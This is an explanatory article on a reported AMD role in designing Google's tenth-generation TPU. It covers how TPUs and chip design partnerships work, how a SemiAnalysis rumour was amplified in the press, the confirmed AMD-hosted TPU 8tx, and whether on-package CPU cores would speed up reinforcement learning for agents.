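# AMD as a reported design partner for Google's TPU, and why Google divides TPU work among several chipmakers

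## What a TPU is and what a chip design partner does

A Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designs for training and running AI models. Google sets the architecture and hires other companies to help turn it into a working chip. For most of the programme's history, it hired Broadcom, an American chipmaker. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that, according to "market chatter", Google was working with AMD, which makes processors and graphics chips, on a tenth-generation TPU, two generations after the TPU 8 chips of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly taps AMD to design next-generation TPU* made the note public. Press reports use "design" for anything from laying out a whole chip to licensing a few circuits, so how much such a deal would matter depends on which part of the work AMD took on.

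### What the chip does

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. For a whole layer and a batch of inputs, most of that arithmetic amounts to multiplying two large matrices. Training sets the weights, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both need enormous numbers of these matrix multiplications.

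An ordinary processor (CPU) can do the job, but slowly, because it repeatedly fetches values from memory, calculates and writes the result back. A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units working at once, but, as Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains, they still access registers or shared memory for every calculation. A TPU connects thousands of multiply-and-add units directly to one another in a grid called a "systolic array". The grid holds the weights, and the data flow in from one side. Each unit adds its product to a running sum and passes the sum to its neighbour, so nothing goes back to memory until the sum reaches the edge of the grid.

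The arrangement is efficient because multiplying large matrices takes many more calculations than input numbers, a property that How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* highlights. Multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiply-and-add steps but only 2*n*² input numbers, so the chip can use each number *n* times after fetching it once. For *n* = 256, the width of the grid in recent TPUs, that is about 16.8 million steps from 131,072 numbers. Norman Jouppi, a senior engineer on the project, said in a talk that the arrangement cuts the energy overhead per calculation more than tenfold (Jouppi, 2025, in *Architectures for the AI Era*).

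A TPU is too specialized to run a word processor or a database, so every TPU system also contains host CPUs, which prepare data and send it to the TPU. The host in the TPU 8t (for training) and TPU 8i (for inference) is Axion, Google's own Arm-based processor, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

Google developed the TPU to avoid having to build more data centres. In *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write that the company had discussed special chips since 2006 but kept concluding that it could use spare capacity in its data centres for free. Then, in 2013, a projection showed that if each user did three minutes of voice search a day, Google would have to double its data centres if it relied on conventional CPUs. The team designed, verified, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months.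 It handled only inference, and on Google's workloads of the time it ran on average 15 to 30 times faster than the Intel CPU and Nvidia GPU in the same data centres. To reduce the risk of delay, the engineers put it on a card that plugged into existing servers rather than integrating it closely with a CPU. AMD is reported to be working on a TPU with CPU cores in the same package, which would reverse that choice.

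One chip is too small to train a large model, so since the second generation Google has wired TPUs directly to one another, bypassing the host computers. In the larger systems, each chip usually links to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose rows wrap around at the ends, which halves the longest route across it. A group of chips joined this way is called a pod. The second-generation pod had 256 chips, while the pod for Ironwood, the seventh generation, has up to 9,216 and the pod for TPU 8t has 9,600. Optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips and let operators route around a broken one. *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* (Patel, Cozma and Wong, 2023) estimates that without those switches, a training run on 2,000 TPUs would lose half its useful output even if every host worked 99.9% of the time. A new partner's chip would have to fit into this system of links, racks and software,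 or Google would have to build another system for it.

### From architecture to data centre

Google's own engineers do the first stage of the design. They decide how large the matrix units are, how much memory the chip carries and how chips connect, and they write the compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the hardware. Jouppi describes the second TPU as jointly designed, from the compiler down to the physical chip. This stage would be the hardest to hand over, because an outside firm would also have to take on the compiler, and customers expect code written for one generation to run on the next.

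Engineers then write the architecture out as an exact description of the chip's logic and simulate it to check that it behaves as they intended. The customer's work ends and the partner's begins around this point, though the boundary has moved from one TPU to another. Patel and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that Google had "primarily" designed its TPUs, with varying amounts of "mid and back-end" help from Broadcom (the back end is the physical side of the work). Tom's Hardware, in its story about AMD, calls Broadcom the "actual silicon designer". The two descriptions can be reconciled, since the first concerns the architecture and the second the silicon.

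Much of any large chip consists of circuit blocks that a company has developed once and reuses, which the trade calls IP (intellectual property). The owner of a block charges a licence fee or includes the cost in the price of the finished chip. The most important blocks in a TPU move data between chips, between the chip and memory, and between the pieces of silicon in one package. By Jouppi's figures, the second TPU had 64 high-speed links, each carrying 40 gigabits a second, for a total of 2.56 terabits a second per chip, and later generations carry more. These data-moving circuits are partly analogue, and engineers spend years tuning them to one manufacturing process. Even a rival with excellent layout engineers therefore needs its own version, proven on the same process, or has to get one from another company.

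Physical layout comes next. It sets where billions of transistors sit and how the wires run between them, so that signals arrive on time and no part of the chip overheats. It also affects how much computing hardware fits on the chip. During the third TPU's design, most of Google's team was still getting the second one running, so it could make only limited changes to the logic. Better layout still freed enough space for a second matrix unit in each core. The partner normally does the layout for a design fee. Google can choose a different firm for the next generation, but changing firms halfway through a chip would mean redoing most of the layout, because it depends on the partner's own blocks and tools.

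The finished layout goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs and charges for the silicon wafers it processes. TSMC of Taiwan made every TPU up to the fifth generation and makes both TPU 8 chips. Switching foundries is slow because a layout drawn for one company's process will not work on another's, and the circuit blocks also have to be adapted to the new process.

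A TPU's memory is supplied separately from its processor. AI chips keep the model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Patel's team noted in 2023 that Samsung and SK Hynix had supplied HBM for TPUs since the second generation. Industry standards govern the connection between HBM and the processor, so a buyer can in principle switch memory makers more easily than foundries, as long as HBM is available.

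Somebody then has to join all this into one component. Chipmaking machines can print only a limited area at a time, and designers who want a bigger processor split it into several small pieces of silicon, or chiplets, that work together as one chip. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* (2025), working from Google's photographs, made out two compute chiplets in the middle of the Ironwood package, eight stacks of HBM along the sides and further chiplets that appear to handle the links to other TPUs. Ordinary packaging cannot carry enough wires between such pieces. Advanced packaging can, and there are several kinds:

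- TSMC's CoWoS sets chiplets and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the wiring.
- TSMC's SoIC bonds one chiplet directly on top of another.
- Intel's EMIB embeds small silicon bridges in the base of the package, only where two pieces meet; the EMIB-T version adds vertical connections through the bridges.

The packaging firm charges for assembly, but the design partner, rather than Google, may reserve the capacity. MediaTek, the Taiwanese chip designer that joined the programme for TPU 8, reportedly booked its own CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Switching packaging methods requires changing the physical design because the connections on each chiplet have to match what lies underneath.

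The factory tests the bare silicon, to avoid mounting expensive memory next to a dead chiplet, and then tests the finished package. The packages are then mounted on boards and built into racks, which are installed on site. Assembly and installation are the easiest steps to give to another company, but the design partner can stay involved in them. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom and pays it "a hefty margin". They also described a sale in which Broadcom delivers complete racks with 400,000 Ironwood chips directly to the AI company Anthropic for about $10 billion, while another firm, Fluidstack, does the cabling and acceptance tests on site. That works out to about $25,000 a chip, including its share of the rack.

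### Who counts as a design partner

A design partner turns a customer's chip architecture into a chip that can be manufactured, contributes its own circuit blocks and often arranges production. Broadcom is the clearest example. In an April 2026 securities filing, it disclosed a long-term agreement to "develop and supply" future TPUs and a separate agreement to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks. A company with only the second agreement would be a parts supplier rather than a design partner.

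Companies involved with the TPU differ in whether they lay out the accelerator itself, contribute their own circuits, package the chip, or only sell a part that sits beside it.

| Kind of firm | Lays out the accelerator | Own circuits in the chip | Packages the chip | Only sells a part beside it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design partner | Yes | Usually | Often arranges it | No | Broadcom |
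| Foundry | No | Rarely | Sometimes | No | TSMC |
| Packaging supplier | No | No | Yes | No | Intel (reported) |
| Supplier of circuit blocks | No | Yes | No | No | Arm, in Google's Axion CPU |
| Supplier of host CPUs | No | No | No | Yes | AMD, for TPU 8tx |

Only the work in the layout column makes a firm a design partner. Mujtaba's *Google Is Reportedly A Major Intel Foundry Customer* relays a press report that Intel would package a coming TPU with EMIB, but that would not give Intel any say in how the accelerator works. AMD is already in the bottom row because Google chose its Epyc processors as hosts for the TPU 8tx, a version for confidential computing, as TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November 2026. That is a sale of CPUs and isn't evidence for or against the report about the tenth generation. If AMD licensed its CPU cores to Google for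 a chip that Broadcom laid out, AMD would be a supplier of circuit blocks rather than a design partner.

Some firms do several of these jobs. TSMC's page on Global UniChip Corp, a Taiwanese design-service company, lists physical layout, packaging, managed production and ready-made blocks for HBM and chiplet links, with TSMC as the foundry. With chiplets, two firms can also each lay out a different piece of the same package. The industry analyst Jon Peddie describes roughly that split, with Broadcom developing the high-performance cores and MediaTek handling input and output. Both would then be design partners, and readers could not tell from a headline about "designing the TPU" which piece either firm had.

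### Why the choice comes years early

Somebody has to pay for a chip's design before a foundry can make the chip for sale. The industry calls this expense non-recurring engineering, which the Taipei Times (2026), in a report on the design firm Alchip, defined as the "one-time cost to research, design, develop and test a new chip". If that cost is *F*, each chip costs *c* to make, and the customer orders *N* chips, the average cost per chip is *F*/*N* + *c*. The best-known estimate of Google's TPU spending, from the research firm Omdia, combines development and manufacturing and totals $6 billion to $9 billion for 2024 (TechNode, 2025).

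Suppose, for illustration, that a chip design costs $400 million. That adds $4,000 to the cost of each chip if the company buys 100,000 of them, but only $200 if it buys two million. If Google split the two million equally between two partners, each with its own complete design, the design cost would rise to $400 a chip, or about $400 million more in total. The $400 is still small next to the $25,000 a chip in the Anthropic sale. Google at its present scale can probably afford a second designer, but a company that buys few chips hardly could.

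Design partners earn most of their money after the design work, when the chip is produced. Global UniChip (GUC) reported that managed production brought in 74% of its sales in December 2025 and one-off design fees 25%. One month at one firm is limited evidence, and Broadcom's mix may differ from GUC's. But the figures suggest why a chipmaker would compete hard for a design contract with seemingly modest fees, since volume orders usually follow the design.

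A TPU's schedule is harder to extend than its budget. The first TPU took 15 months to develop, but it had no HBM and no links to other TPUs. In 2023, Patel and his colleagues put the usual time from the start of development to large-scale deployment at four years. According to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8*, Google now releases a new generation about every year, whereas the third and fourth were three years apart. Together, these figures imply that Google has around four generations in progress at any time. Generations have overlapped since the first TPU, which was still being manufactured when Google began work on the second.

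The tenth generation fits the pattern. The news site The Information reported that Google was talking to Samsung about making part of a future TPU codenamed Icefish, which was still being designed and was due for mass production in 2028, according to Neowin's *Google's next-gen Tensor AI chips might be produced by Samsung, report says*. Nasir's *Google is in talks with Samsung to build next-gen 'Icefish' TPU* identifies it as the tenth generation. The talks are about manufacturing and don't settle who lays out the chip, and the generation may well include more than one chip. If AMD has a part in any of them, its engineers would need to be working on it in 2026, about two years before anyone outside could buy or examine the chip.

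## What the August 2026 reports about AMD say, and how strong the evidence is

The August stories about AMD and the TPU all appear to come from four sentences in a note that SemiAnalysis sent to its clients. An X user called "Sean" quoted the sentences, and on 16 August 2026 Anton Shilov of Tom's Hardware based a news story on the post. Within three days, other outlets had carried the story in at least two languages. None of those outlets appears to have had its own source. Neither Google nor AMD appears to have confirmed the claim, denied it or publicly declined to comment by early December.

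### How the claim spread

SemiAnalysis based the claim on "market chatter", which means talk among investors, suppliers and other analysts. The firm cited no person or document in the passage, so a reader can't tell whether the talk came from an engineer on the project or from a trader who heard it third-hand.

The first news story was less cautious than SemiAnalysis. Shilov quoted the passage in full but opened by stating that Google "has teamed up with AMD". The headline kept the word "reportedly" but said Google had tapped AMD "to design" a TPU, where SemiAnalysis had written only "working with". A day later, the Chinese hardware site 超能网 dropped "reportedly" too, in *谷歌邀请AMD设计下一代TPU* (2026). Its headline translates as "Google invites AMD to design next-generation TPU" and uses "may" only for the CPU cores.

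Translation removed more of the uncertainty. On 18 August, *传谷歌(GOOGL.US)携手AMD(AMD.US)打造下一代AI芯片 Wedbush直呼“行业或将巨变”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 智通财经, said there had recently been reports of Google developing its next TPU with AMD. The English version, Zhitongcaijing's *Rumor has it that Google (GOOGL.US) will join hands with AMD (AMD.US)* (2026), reads like a machine translation (it calls the chipmaker Marvell "Mywell Technology"). It says the news service itself has learned that Google "is cooperating with AMD". It also says SemiAnalysis believes that Google "will use AMD to design the 10th generation TPU", a much stronger claim than chatter.

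SemiAnalysis had suggested that AMD's CPU designs "could also be a draw". Other writers turned this possible motive into a description of the project. The technology site tbreak reports that the project "centres on a hybrid design" with CPU cores in the TPU's package. *Reports* (Patrizio, 2026), a Network World story, describes the companies as "exploring a hybrid AI accelerator". It credits a number of industry reports and links to the Tom's Hardware story, the post on X and a Seeking Alpha item about a stockbroker's comment on the same rumour.

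Several outlets were more careful. IT之家's *传闻谷歌找上 AMD，扩展 TPU v10 合作对象* (2026) opens its headline with the Chinese for "rumour has it", and its text describes a leaked SemiAnalysis report that passes on market rumour. (It also credits AMD with strength in "SoC", a system on one chip, where SemiAnalysis wrote "SoIC", TSMC's method of stacking chiplets.) Multiplayer.it, an Italian games site, used "could" in its headline, *Google potrebbe collaborare con AMD per la TPU di decima generazione*. *Marvell, AMD Reportedly Shake Up Google TPU Race*, from the market researcher TrendForce's news service, included "if confirmed" in the text, but its headline used one "reportedly" for both the AMD rumour and an agreement with Google that Marvell had disclosed that same week.

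The number of outlets carrying the story doesn't strengthen the evidence, because they would all have published the same thing if the chatter had been wrong. The case for AMD's involvement is only as strong as what SemiAnalysis heard, and SemiAnalysis hasn't said publicly what that was.

### What SemiAnalysis claimed and what Tom's Hardware inferred

The note's only factual claim about the collaboration is that Google is working with AMD on a project in the tenth generation. SemiAnalysis did not say which chip it meant, what AMD's job was, or whether the two companies were still talking, had signed a contract or had engineers at work. "Working with" could describe a supplier of circuit blocks just as well as a design partner.

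SemiAnalysis added that this would be AMD's "first real involvement in a custom AI ASIC project", even though AMD has a custom silicon team, best known for its game console processors. An ASIC is a chip designed for one customer or one kind of work. The remark narrows the claim slightly but isn't a second piece of evidence for it. AMD already sells host CPUs for servers that use other companies' AI chips, so "first real involvement" implies something closer to the accelerator than another CPU sale.

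SemiAnalysis offered two possible reasons why Google might want AMD. The first is packaging. SemiAnalysis rates AMD's designs and experience highly, "especially in advanced packaging and SoIC". SoIC is TSMC's technology, so AMD's advantage would be knowing how to design chips for it, as it has done for its own processors and AI chips. The second is CPU cores. SemiAnalysis says Google and its customers are "pushing for TPUs with on-package CPU cores" for reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores the results of a model's actions and uses the scores to improve the model.

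SemiAnalysis stated the demand for hybrid TPUs, which would include CPU cores, as fact rather than chatter, but that demand is no evidence that AMD is building one. Google could try putting cores from its own Axion processor in the package. AMD could also be working on a TPU without CPU cores, if Google mainly wanted help with stacking chiplets. The headlines about a hybrid chip are accurate only if the chatter is right and SemiAnalysis guessed the motive correctly.

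Tom's Hardware went further than the quoted SemiAnalysis passage by concluding that AMD was unlikely to be working on the v10i for inference or the v10t for training. Shilov reasoned that Google has developed nine generations of TPU with Broadcom as the silicon designer, so it "hardly needs AMD to design a conventional TPU". In Shilov's view, Google would instead want something that a CPU maker like AMD could provide, such as CPU designs, programmable logic, interconnects or packaging know-how.

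The weak point in this argument is the assumption that Google would add a designer only if it needed one. By the same reasoning, Google didn't need MediaTek for a conventional TPU, yet MediaTek reportedly joined the programme for TPU 8. A buyer may take on another designer for a lower price or a more secure supply even when the existing one does good work. TrendForce interpreted the rumour differently, writing that AMD's entry could give MediaTek a formidable new rival, since market watchers believe that MediaTek won work on the eighth generation and perhaps the ninth. That interpretation makes most sense if AMD might compete for conventional TPU work.

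Neither outlet had evidence about which chip AMD was working on. Shilov's conclusion seems somewhat more likely than TrendForce's, because AMD sells AI chips that compete with the TPU and would be an odd choice for a layout job that several other firms could do. But that isn't a reason to expect a hybrid TPU in particular, since Shilov also lists three other things AMD could bring.

Two days after the report appeared, Matt Bryson, an analyst at the brokerage Wedbush Securities, called it a rumour, according to Zhitongcaijing. He thought it would be a trend worth watching if Google did pick AMD over Broadcom, Marvell or Intel. In his view, the rumour alone showed how valuable chip-design skills and ready-made circuit blocks had become, and that competition among chipmakers need not be zero-sum while hardware is scarce.

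The headline on that story said that, according to Wedbush, the industry "may change dramatically", which is stronger than anything in the quoted comment. Seeking Alpha's item on the same comment used the weaker phrase "could be significant". Bryson was assessing what the deal would mean if it were real and offered no confirmation that it was. Investors don't seem to have been very enthusiastic either. AMD's shares were down more than 3% and Google's nearly 1% before the US market opened on 18 August, though share prices move for many reasons.

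### Who SemiAnalysis writes for

SemiAnalysis publishes a newsletter open to anyone and sells more detailed research by subscription. In its article on the seventh-generation TPU, it listed an Accelerator Industry Model, a Datacenter Industry Model and a service called Core Research. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis said the accelerator model included Google's quarterly TPU shipments and estimates for various ninth- and tenth-generation chips, so the firm was already selling forecasts about the generation in question.

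These clients pay partly to hear things early. SemiAnalysis wrote that its subscribers had seen the implications of Google's outside TPU sales "well before this was announced". The firm therefore has a reason, and not an improper one, to pass on rumours before anyone can confirm them. An investor who reads dozens of such notes can give a rumour little weight, but people who see it as a headline on a news site have no other notes to compare it with.

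The firm's wording also hints at whether it has checked a claim. When it told clients in August 2025 about a jump in TPU orders, it wrote that "we saw massive upward revisions" in the supply chain, which implies that it had seen some evidence itself. In a July 2026 note that SemiAnalysis later reprinted for the public, it used "industry chatter suggests" for its view of a Gemini model that Google had not yet released. Two examples don't establish a rule, but the firm seems to use "chatter" for things it has heard and not checked.

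SemiAnalysis's record on the TPU is a reason to take its note seriously. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) wrote in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that the firm had been "proven right over and over again" as Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta became TPU customers. The firm is judging its own record here, although Oracle, for one, has since said that it will offer TPUs on its cloud. The record also concerns who buys TPUs, and orders and shipments provide far more evidence of that than is available about who is designing a chip two years from production.

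### What Google and AMD have announced

On 9 November 2026 Google and AMD did announce joint work on a TPU system. Google's announcement, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), presented two additions to the eighth TPU generation, and AMD announced that its fifth-generation Epyc processors are the host CPUs in one of them, the TPU 8tx. The 8tx uses the same accelerator silicon as the TPU 8t from April, with different hosts and a different network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*.

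The 8tx is for confidential computing. Cloud companies routinely encrypt customers' data on disks and on the network, but a program normally needs the data unencrypted in memory to work on it. Anyone who controls the server could then read it. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypts the memory of each customer's virtual machine with a separate key, and a small security processor inside the CPU holds the keys. The cloud company's software can start and stop the virtual machine but can't read what is in it.

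An AI chip complicates this, because the data have to leave the CPU. TechRadar describes how the 8tx extends the protection to the TPU:

1. The host checks each TPU's identity and security configuration.
2. If the TPU passes, the host gives it direct access to the protected memory.
3. Prompts, model weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU.
4. While the TPU is calculating, hardware isolation protects them.

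Google and AMD have not published some key details of the security design, so outsiders can't yet judge how well it works. The protection matters more when TPUs are installed outside Google's own buildings, because other people then have physical access to the machines. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres.

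The choice of AMD is a little surprising because Google had just moved away from x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make and for which most server software was written. Earlier systems had used x86, but at the Hot Chips conference in August, Google presented the TPU 8i with one Axion for every two TPUs, ServeTheHome reported. Google went back to x86 for one system with the 8tx.

Google hasn't given a reason. TechRadar found a likely one in Google's documentation, where every supported type of confidential virtual machine runs on AMD's SEV or Intel's equivalent, and none runs on Axion. Customers buy the 8tx for its security, and Google would have had to qualify a new security design on Axion before selling it. That would explain choosing x86 over Axion, but not AMD over Intel. Google may have chosen AMD partly because, according to AMD, Google's security experts have reviewed the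 firmware of AMD's security processor in depth.

The choice of AMD processor was also conservative. It belongs to a family that AMD launched in October 2024, although AMD has a newer one, Venice. TechRadar cites ServeTheHome as saying that the older processor matches the speed of the TPU 8t's connection, so a newer one would not have moved data to the TPU any faster. The older processor also suited Google's schedule for qualifying the system in 2027.

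None of this involves AMD designing the accelerator. The Epyc processors sit in their own sockets, whereas the rumoured hybrid would have CPU cores in the TPU's package. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces AMD's announcement at length. The announcement concerns only host processors, and in it Lohmeyer speaks of "pairing" Epyc with "our 8th-generation TPU architecture".

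AMD also routinely supplies host CPUs. *AMD, 구글 AI 반도체에 서버용 CPU 공급…AI 인프라 협력 확대* (박, 2026) reports AMD's count of more than ten large cloud companies and AI laboratories that have chosen Epyc for this role. Some of these Epyc systems contain Nvidia's GPUs, and nobody takes that as a sign that AMD helps design Nvidia's chips. Google could easily have bought the same CPUs without an AMD project in the tenth generation, or chosen other CPUs while such a project went ahead.

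TechRadar thinks the 8tx lends some credence to future collaboration between the two companies, and it does, slightly. The deal is a public case of Google preferring AMD's processor to its own, which makes it a bit easier to believe that Google would want AMD's cores in a TPU. But Google apparently chose AMD's processor for its security record as a finished product with its own firmware, and CPU cores inside a new package would need to establish a new record.

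### What the companies' silence is worth

AMD (2026) published its second-quarter results on 4 August, twelve days before the Tom's Hardware story, so analysts' first chance to ask about the story on a quarterly call came on 3 November. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, talked about demand for Epyc and about winning major orders for "head nodes", the host servers in an AI system, from some of the largest model developers. A Chinese summary of the call, 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), lists the main topics as limits on supply, the weak PC market and the accounting for customers' warrants (rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price). The TPU was not among the main topics, though someone may still have raised it.

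AMD's silence is weak evidence against the reported TPU work, even though AMD would presumably like investors to know about a large new customer for custom chips. TrendForce notes that MediaTek has never officially confirmed its own TPU business, although the industry widely regards Google as a major MediaTek customer and Google has already announced the TPU 8 chips. AMD could likewise be staying silent about a chip that isn't due until 2028.

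### What would count as confirmation

A securities filing would be the best evidence of AMD's role. Broadcom's filing in April named Google and described the work, and AMD could file something similar, particularly if its deal gave Google a right to buy AMD shares, as Marvell's deal does with Marvell shares. A statement from Google would also suffice, perhaps when it presents the tenth generation or describes the chip at a technical conference. A news report with its own sources at Google, AMD or TSMC would be weaker, but it would be the first evidence independent of the SemiAnalysis note. The Information published this kind of report on Google's talks with Samsung about the Icefish chip, but nothing comparable has appeared about AMD.

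The wording of any confirmation or denial will matter as much as its source. If Google announces that Epyc processors host a tenth-generation TPU, that will repeat the 8tx arrangement on a newer system. A licence for AMD's CPU cores would confirm the report but would not make AMD a design partner. Google could also truthfully deny that AMD is designing its next training chip even if AMD is working on another chip in the same generation.

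## The hybrid TPU: what CPU cores in the same package would do

According to SemiAnalysis, Google and its customers want CPU cores in the TPU's package, rather than in separate chips, for reinforcement learning (RL). RL uses a lot of CPU time, particularly for training an agent, a model that works through tools such as a command line or a web browser. But a shared package would mainly speed up the movement of data between CPU and accelerator, which researchers found took very little of the time. Starting and running the software that agents use takes much longer.

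### One training cycle

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at fixing software bugs. The model tries many bugs, often several times each, and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. One cycle has five steps:

1. CPUs prepare an environment for each attempt, typically an isolated copy of the faulty program and some tools for working on it.
2. An accelerator runs the model, which generates an action, such as a command to open a file.
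3. A CPU executes the command and sends back the output, which the model reads before it chooses its next action.
4. When the attempt ends, a CPU scores it, for example by running the program's tests. If no test can settle whether the attempt succeeded, a second model may judge it, usually on an accelerator.
5. Accelerators use the scores to update the model's weights, then send the new weights to the accelerators that will run the model in the next cycle.

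Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the attempt ends. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes 30 to 50 rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Engineers call the first three steps the rollout.

### Where the time goes

Gao and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology timed this cycle while training a small model on 32 Nvidia GPUs, with 128 attempts in each batch. The average cycle took 366 seconds. Running the model took 54% of that time, updating it 23%, starting the environments 15%, and various overheads the other 8%. The CPU steps therefore took between 15% and 23% of the cycle, depending on how much of the overhead was CPU work.

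Those cycles ran without failures. In about one in ten cycles of Alibaba's production jobs, some environments failed to start properly. The average then rose to 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the rollout. Many environments were downloading their software at once, which overloaded the network, and launching them strained the CPU servers' processors and disks. Alibaba's engineers fixed this mainly by keeping copies of the software closer to those servers, after which more than 99.99% of start-ups succeeded. CPU cores next to the accelerator would have had to download the same software.

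*ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a heavier CPU load in command-line tasks, where agents spent 47.1% of their time waiting for commands to run. That percentage isn't comparable with Alibaba's, because it leaves out starting the environments, scoring the results and updating the model. The average command took 1.69 seconds, which is surprisingly long given that about two-fifths of the commands just displayed file contents. Much of the delay probably came from the sandbox service (the system that runs each agent's commands in isolation) rather than the computation itself.

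Other measurements support that explanation. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) ran fixed sequences of 150 coding actions on four kinds of sandbox, without a model. A sequence took 23.4 seconds on the fastest and 42.5 on the slowest, or roughly 0.16 to 0.28 seconds per action. Over a million attempts, the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time. The researchers all work at Daytona, which provides sandboxes, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the delays they measured per action were far shorter than 1.69 seconds, which suggests that the choice of sandbox matters a lot.

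Some of the overhead comes from passing each command through an extra terminal program, as conventional systems do. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes removing that program to make every command faster. With many agents running at once, such delays can take more time than running the model. They matter even more when every attempt in a batch has to finish before training can continue, because one slow test run can then hold up the whole batch. *BunshinRL* (2026) points out that running the model faster doesn't remove this wait.

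Some larger figures don't measure CPU load alone. *PEARL* (2026) reports that rollout took 81.8% of the time in a SWE-bench experiment, even with four times as many GPUs as training. But rollout includes running the model on those GPUs, so the figure is weak evidence of the load on CPUs.

A faster accelerator increases the CPU's share of the running time, because the model finishes sooner while the tools take as long as before. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) saw this effect when running agents that were already trained. On a machine with an Intel CPU and one of Nvidia's slower GPUs, a coding agent spent 25% of its time running tools on one set of tasks and 38% on another. On a machine with Nvidia's Grace CPU and its faster H200 GPU, the share rose as high as 65%, even though that machine has a fast direct link between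 the CPU and GPU. Some of the researchers work at Intel, which has an interest in selling more CPUs, but the effect follows from simple arithmetic.

### What faster transfers would gain

Alibaba's environments ran on separate clusters of CPU servers, so every exchange between model and environment crossed a network. Gao and colleagues found that an exchange added only 0.02 seconds on average and 1.4 seconds at worst, so moving the CPUs closer would usually have saved little time. Commands and their output are mostly text, and the largest exchange was 2.7 megabytes.

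Only the transfer of the model's weights was slow, taking 38.6 to 157 seconds depending on the model's size. The weights move from the accelerators that train the model to others that run it, and adding CPU cores to each package wouldn't speed up that transfer. Alibaba's engineers cut the wait to between 1.4 and 9.6 seconds by sending the weights while other work continued.

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up that faster transfers could bring. Let *f* be the share of each cycle spent on transfers, and suppose the hybrid chip makes them *k* times faster. If the old cycle took one unit of time, the new one takes (1 − *f*) for everything else plus *f*/*k* for the transfers. The speed-up is therefore 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

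| Share of the cycle spent on transfers | Speed-up if transfers are 5 times faster | Speed-up if transfers take no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.32 | 1.43 |

The 10% and 30% shares and the factor of five are illustrative, since nobody has published measurements of a hybrid TPU. The 0.3% is a rough estimate from Alibaba's figures. Fifty exchanges at 0.02 seconds each add up to one second of a 366-second cycle. For transfers to reach 10% of that cycle, each exchange would have to take about 0.73 seconds, more than 35 times the measured average.

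By the same formula, speeding up the sandboxes would help more. In the command-line tasks, agents spent 47.1% of their time waiting for commands to run, so if commands ran five times as fast, the agents would finish about 1.6 times as fast. A shared package wouldn't achieve that by itself, because most of the wait isn't caused by the distance between the chips.

Software can also reduce the wait. Montgomery and colleagues trained a small model to predict each command's output while the command was still running, so that the agent could start its next action early. The prediction was exactly right 66.4% of the time, and when it was wrong, the system discarded the agent's early work. This cut the agents' time by 9.3% for a smaller model and 14.2% for a larger one, although the predicting model needed eight GPUs of its own.

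Transfers could matter more in other kinds of RL. *CPUs are Back*, a SemiAnalysis article (Wong and Patel, 2026), lists physics simulations among the jobs that CPUs do in RL. If a simulation advances in steps of a few thousandths of a second and returns images rather than text, a network delay of 0.02 seconds would be longer than the step. Google works on robotics and simulated worlds, and it may have its own measurements that favour on-package cores.

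### Three jobs for the CPU cores

On-package cores would be most useful for hosting the accelerator. Every TPU needs a host, and the two exchange small, frequent messages, so a short path between them helps. Hosting also takes few processors, and the number is fairly predictable. Wong and Patel count two x86 CPUs for eight seventh-generation TPUs and one CPU for four accelerators in Amazon's Trainium3 system. With enough cores in the package, Google could leave out the separate host and its memory, which would save space and parts even if training ran no faster.

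Google has reduced the host CPU's workload. On the TPU 8t, network cards and storage can exchange data with the TPU's memory without going through the host, as Gupta and Mugazambi describe. Because the host handles less data, moving it closer to the TPU would bring less benefit.

The talk of RL suggests that the cores would run the environments, which would be a much bigger job. Cores in the package could avoid the network and perhaps some of the overhead of a remote sandbox service, but so could an ordinary CPU elsewhere in the same server. A message between chips on one board takes millionths of a second, which hardly matters when a command takes a tenth of a second or more. The CPUs that run environments need to be near the accelerators, but not necessarily in the same package. Wong and Patel wrote in February 2026 that RL requires large CPU clusters "located close to the main GPU clusters",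 which supports putting CPU servers nearby.

Scoring suits on-package cores poorly because the work comes in bursts. Gao and colleagues reserved four GPUs for a model that judged attempts, and those GPUs were busy only 7.4% of the time. Sending the work to a pool shared by many jobs was far more efficient. In a separate test, it cut the average rollout time from 158 seconds to 77 because the GPUs previously reserved for judging could run the agent instead. These results are for GPUs, but scoring that only needs a CPU comes in the same bursts, so cores that belong to one accelerator would often be idle.

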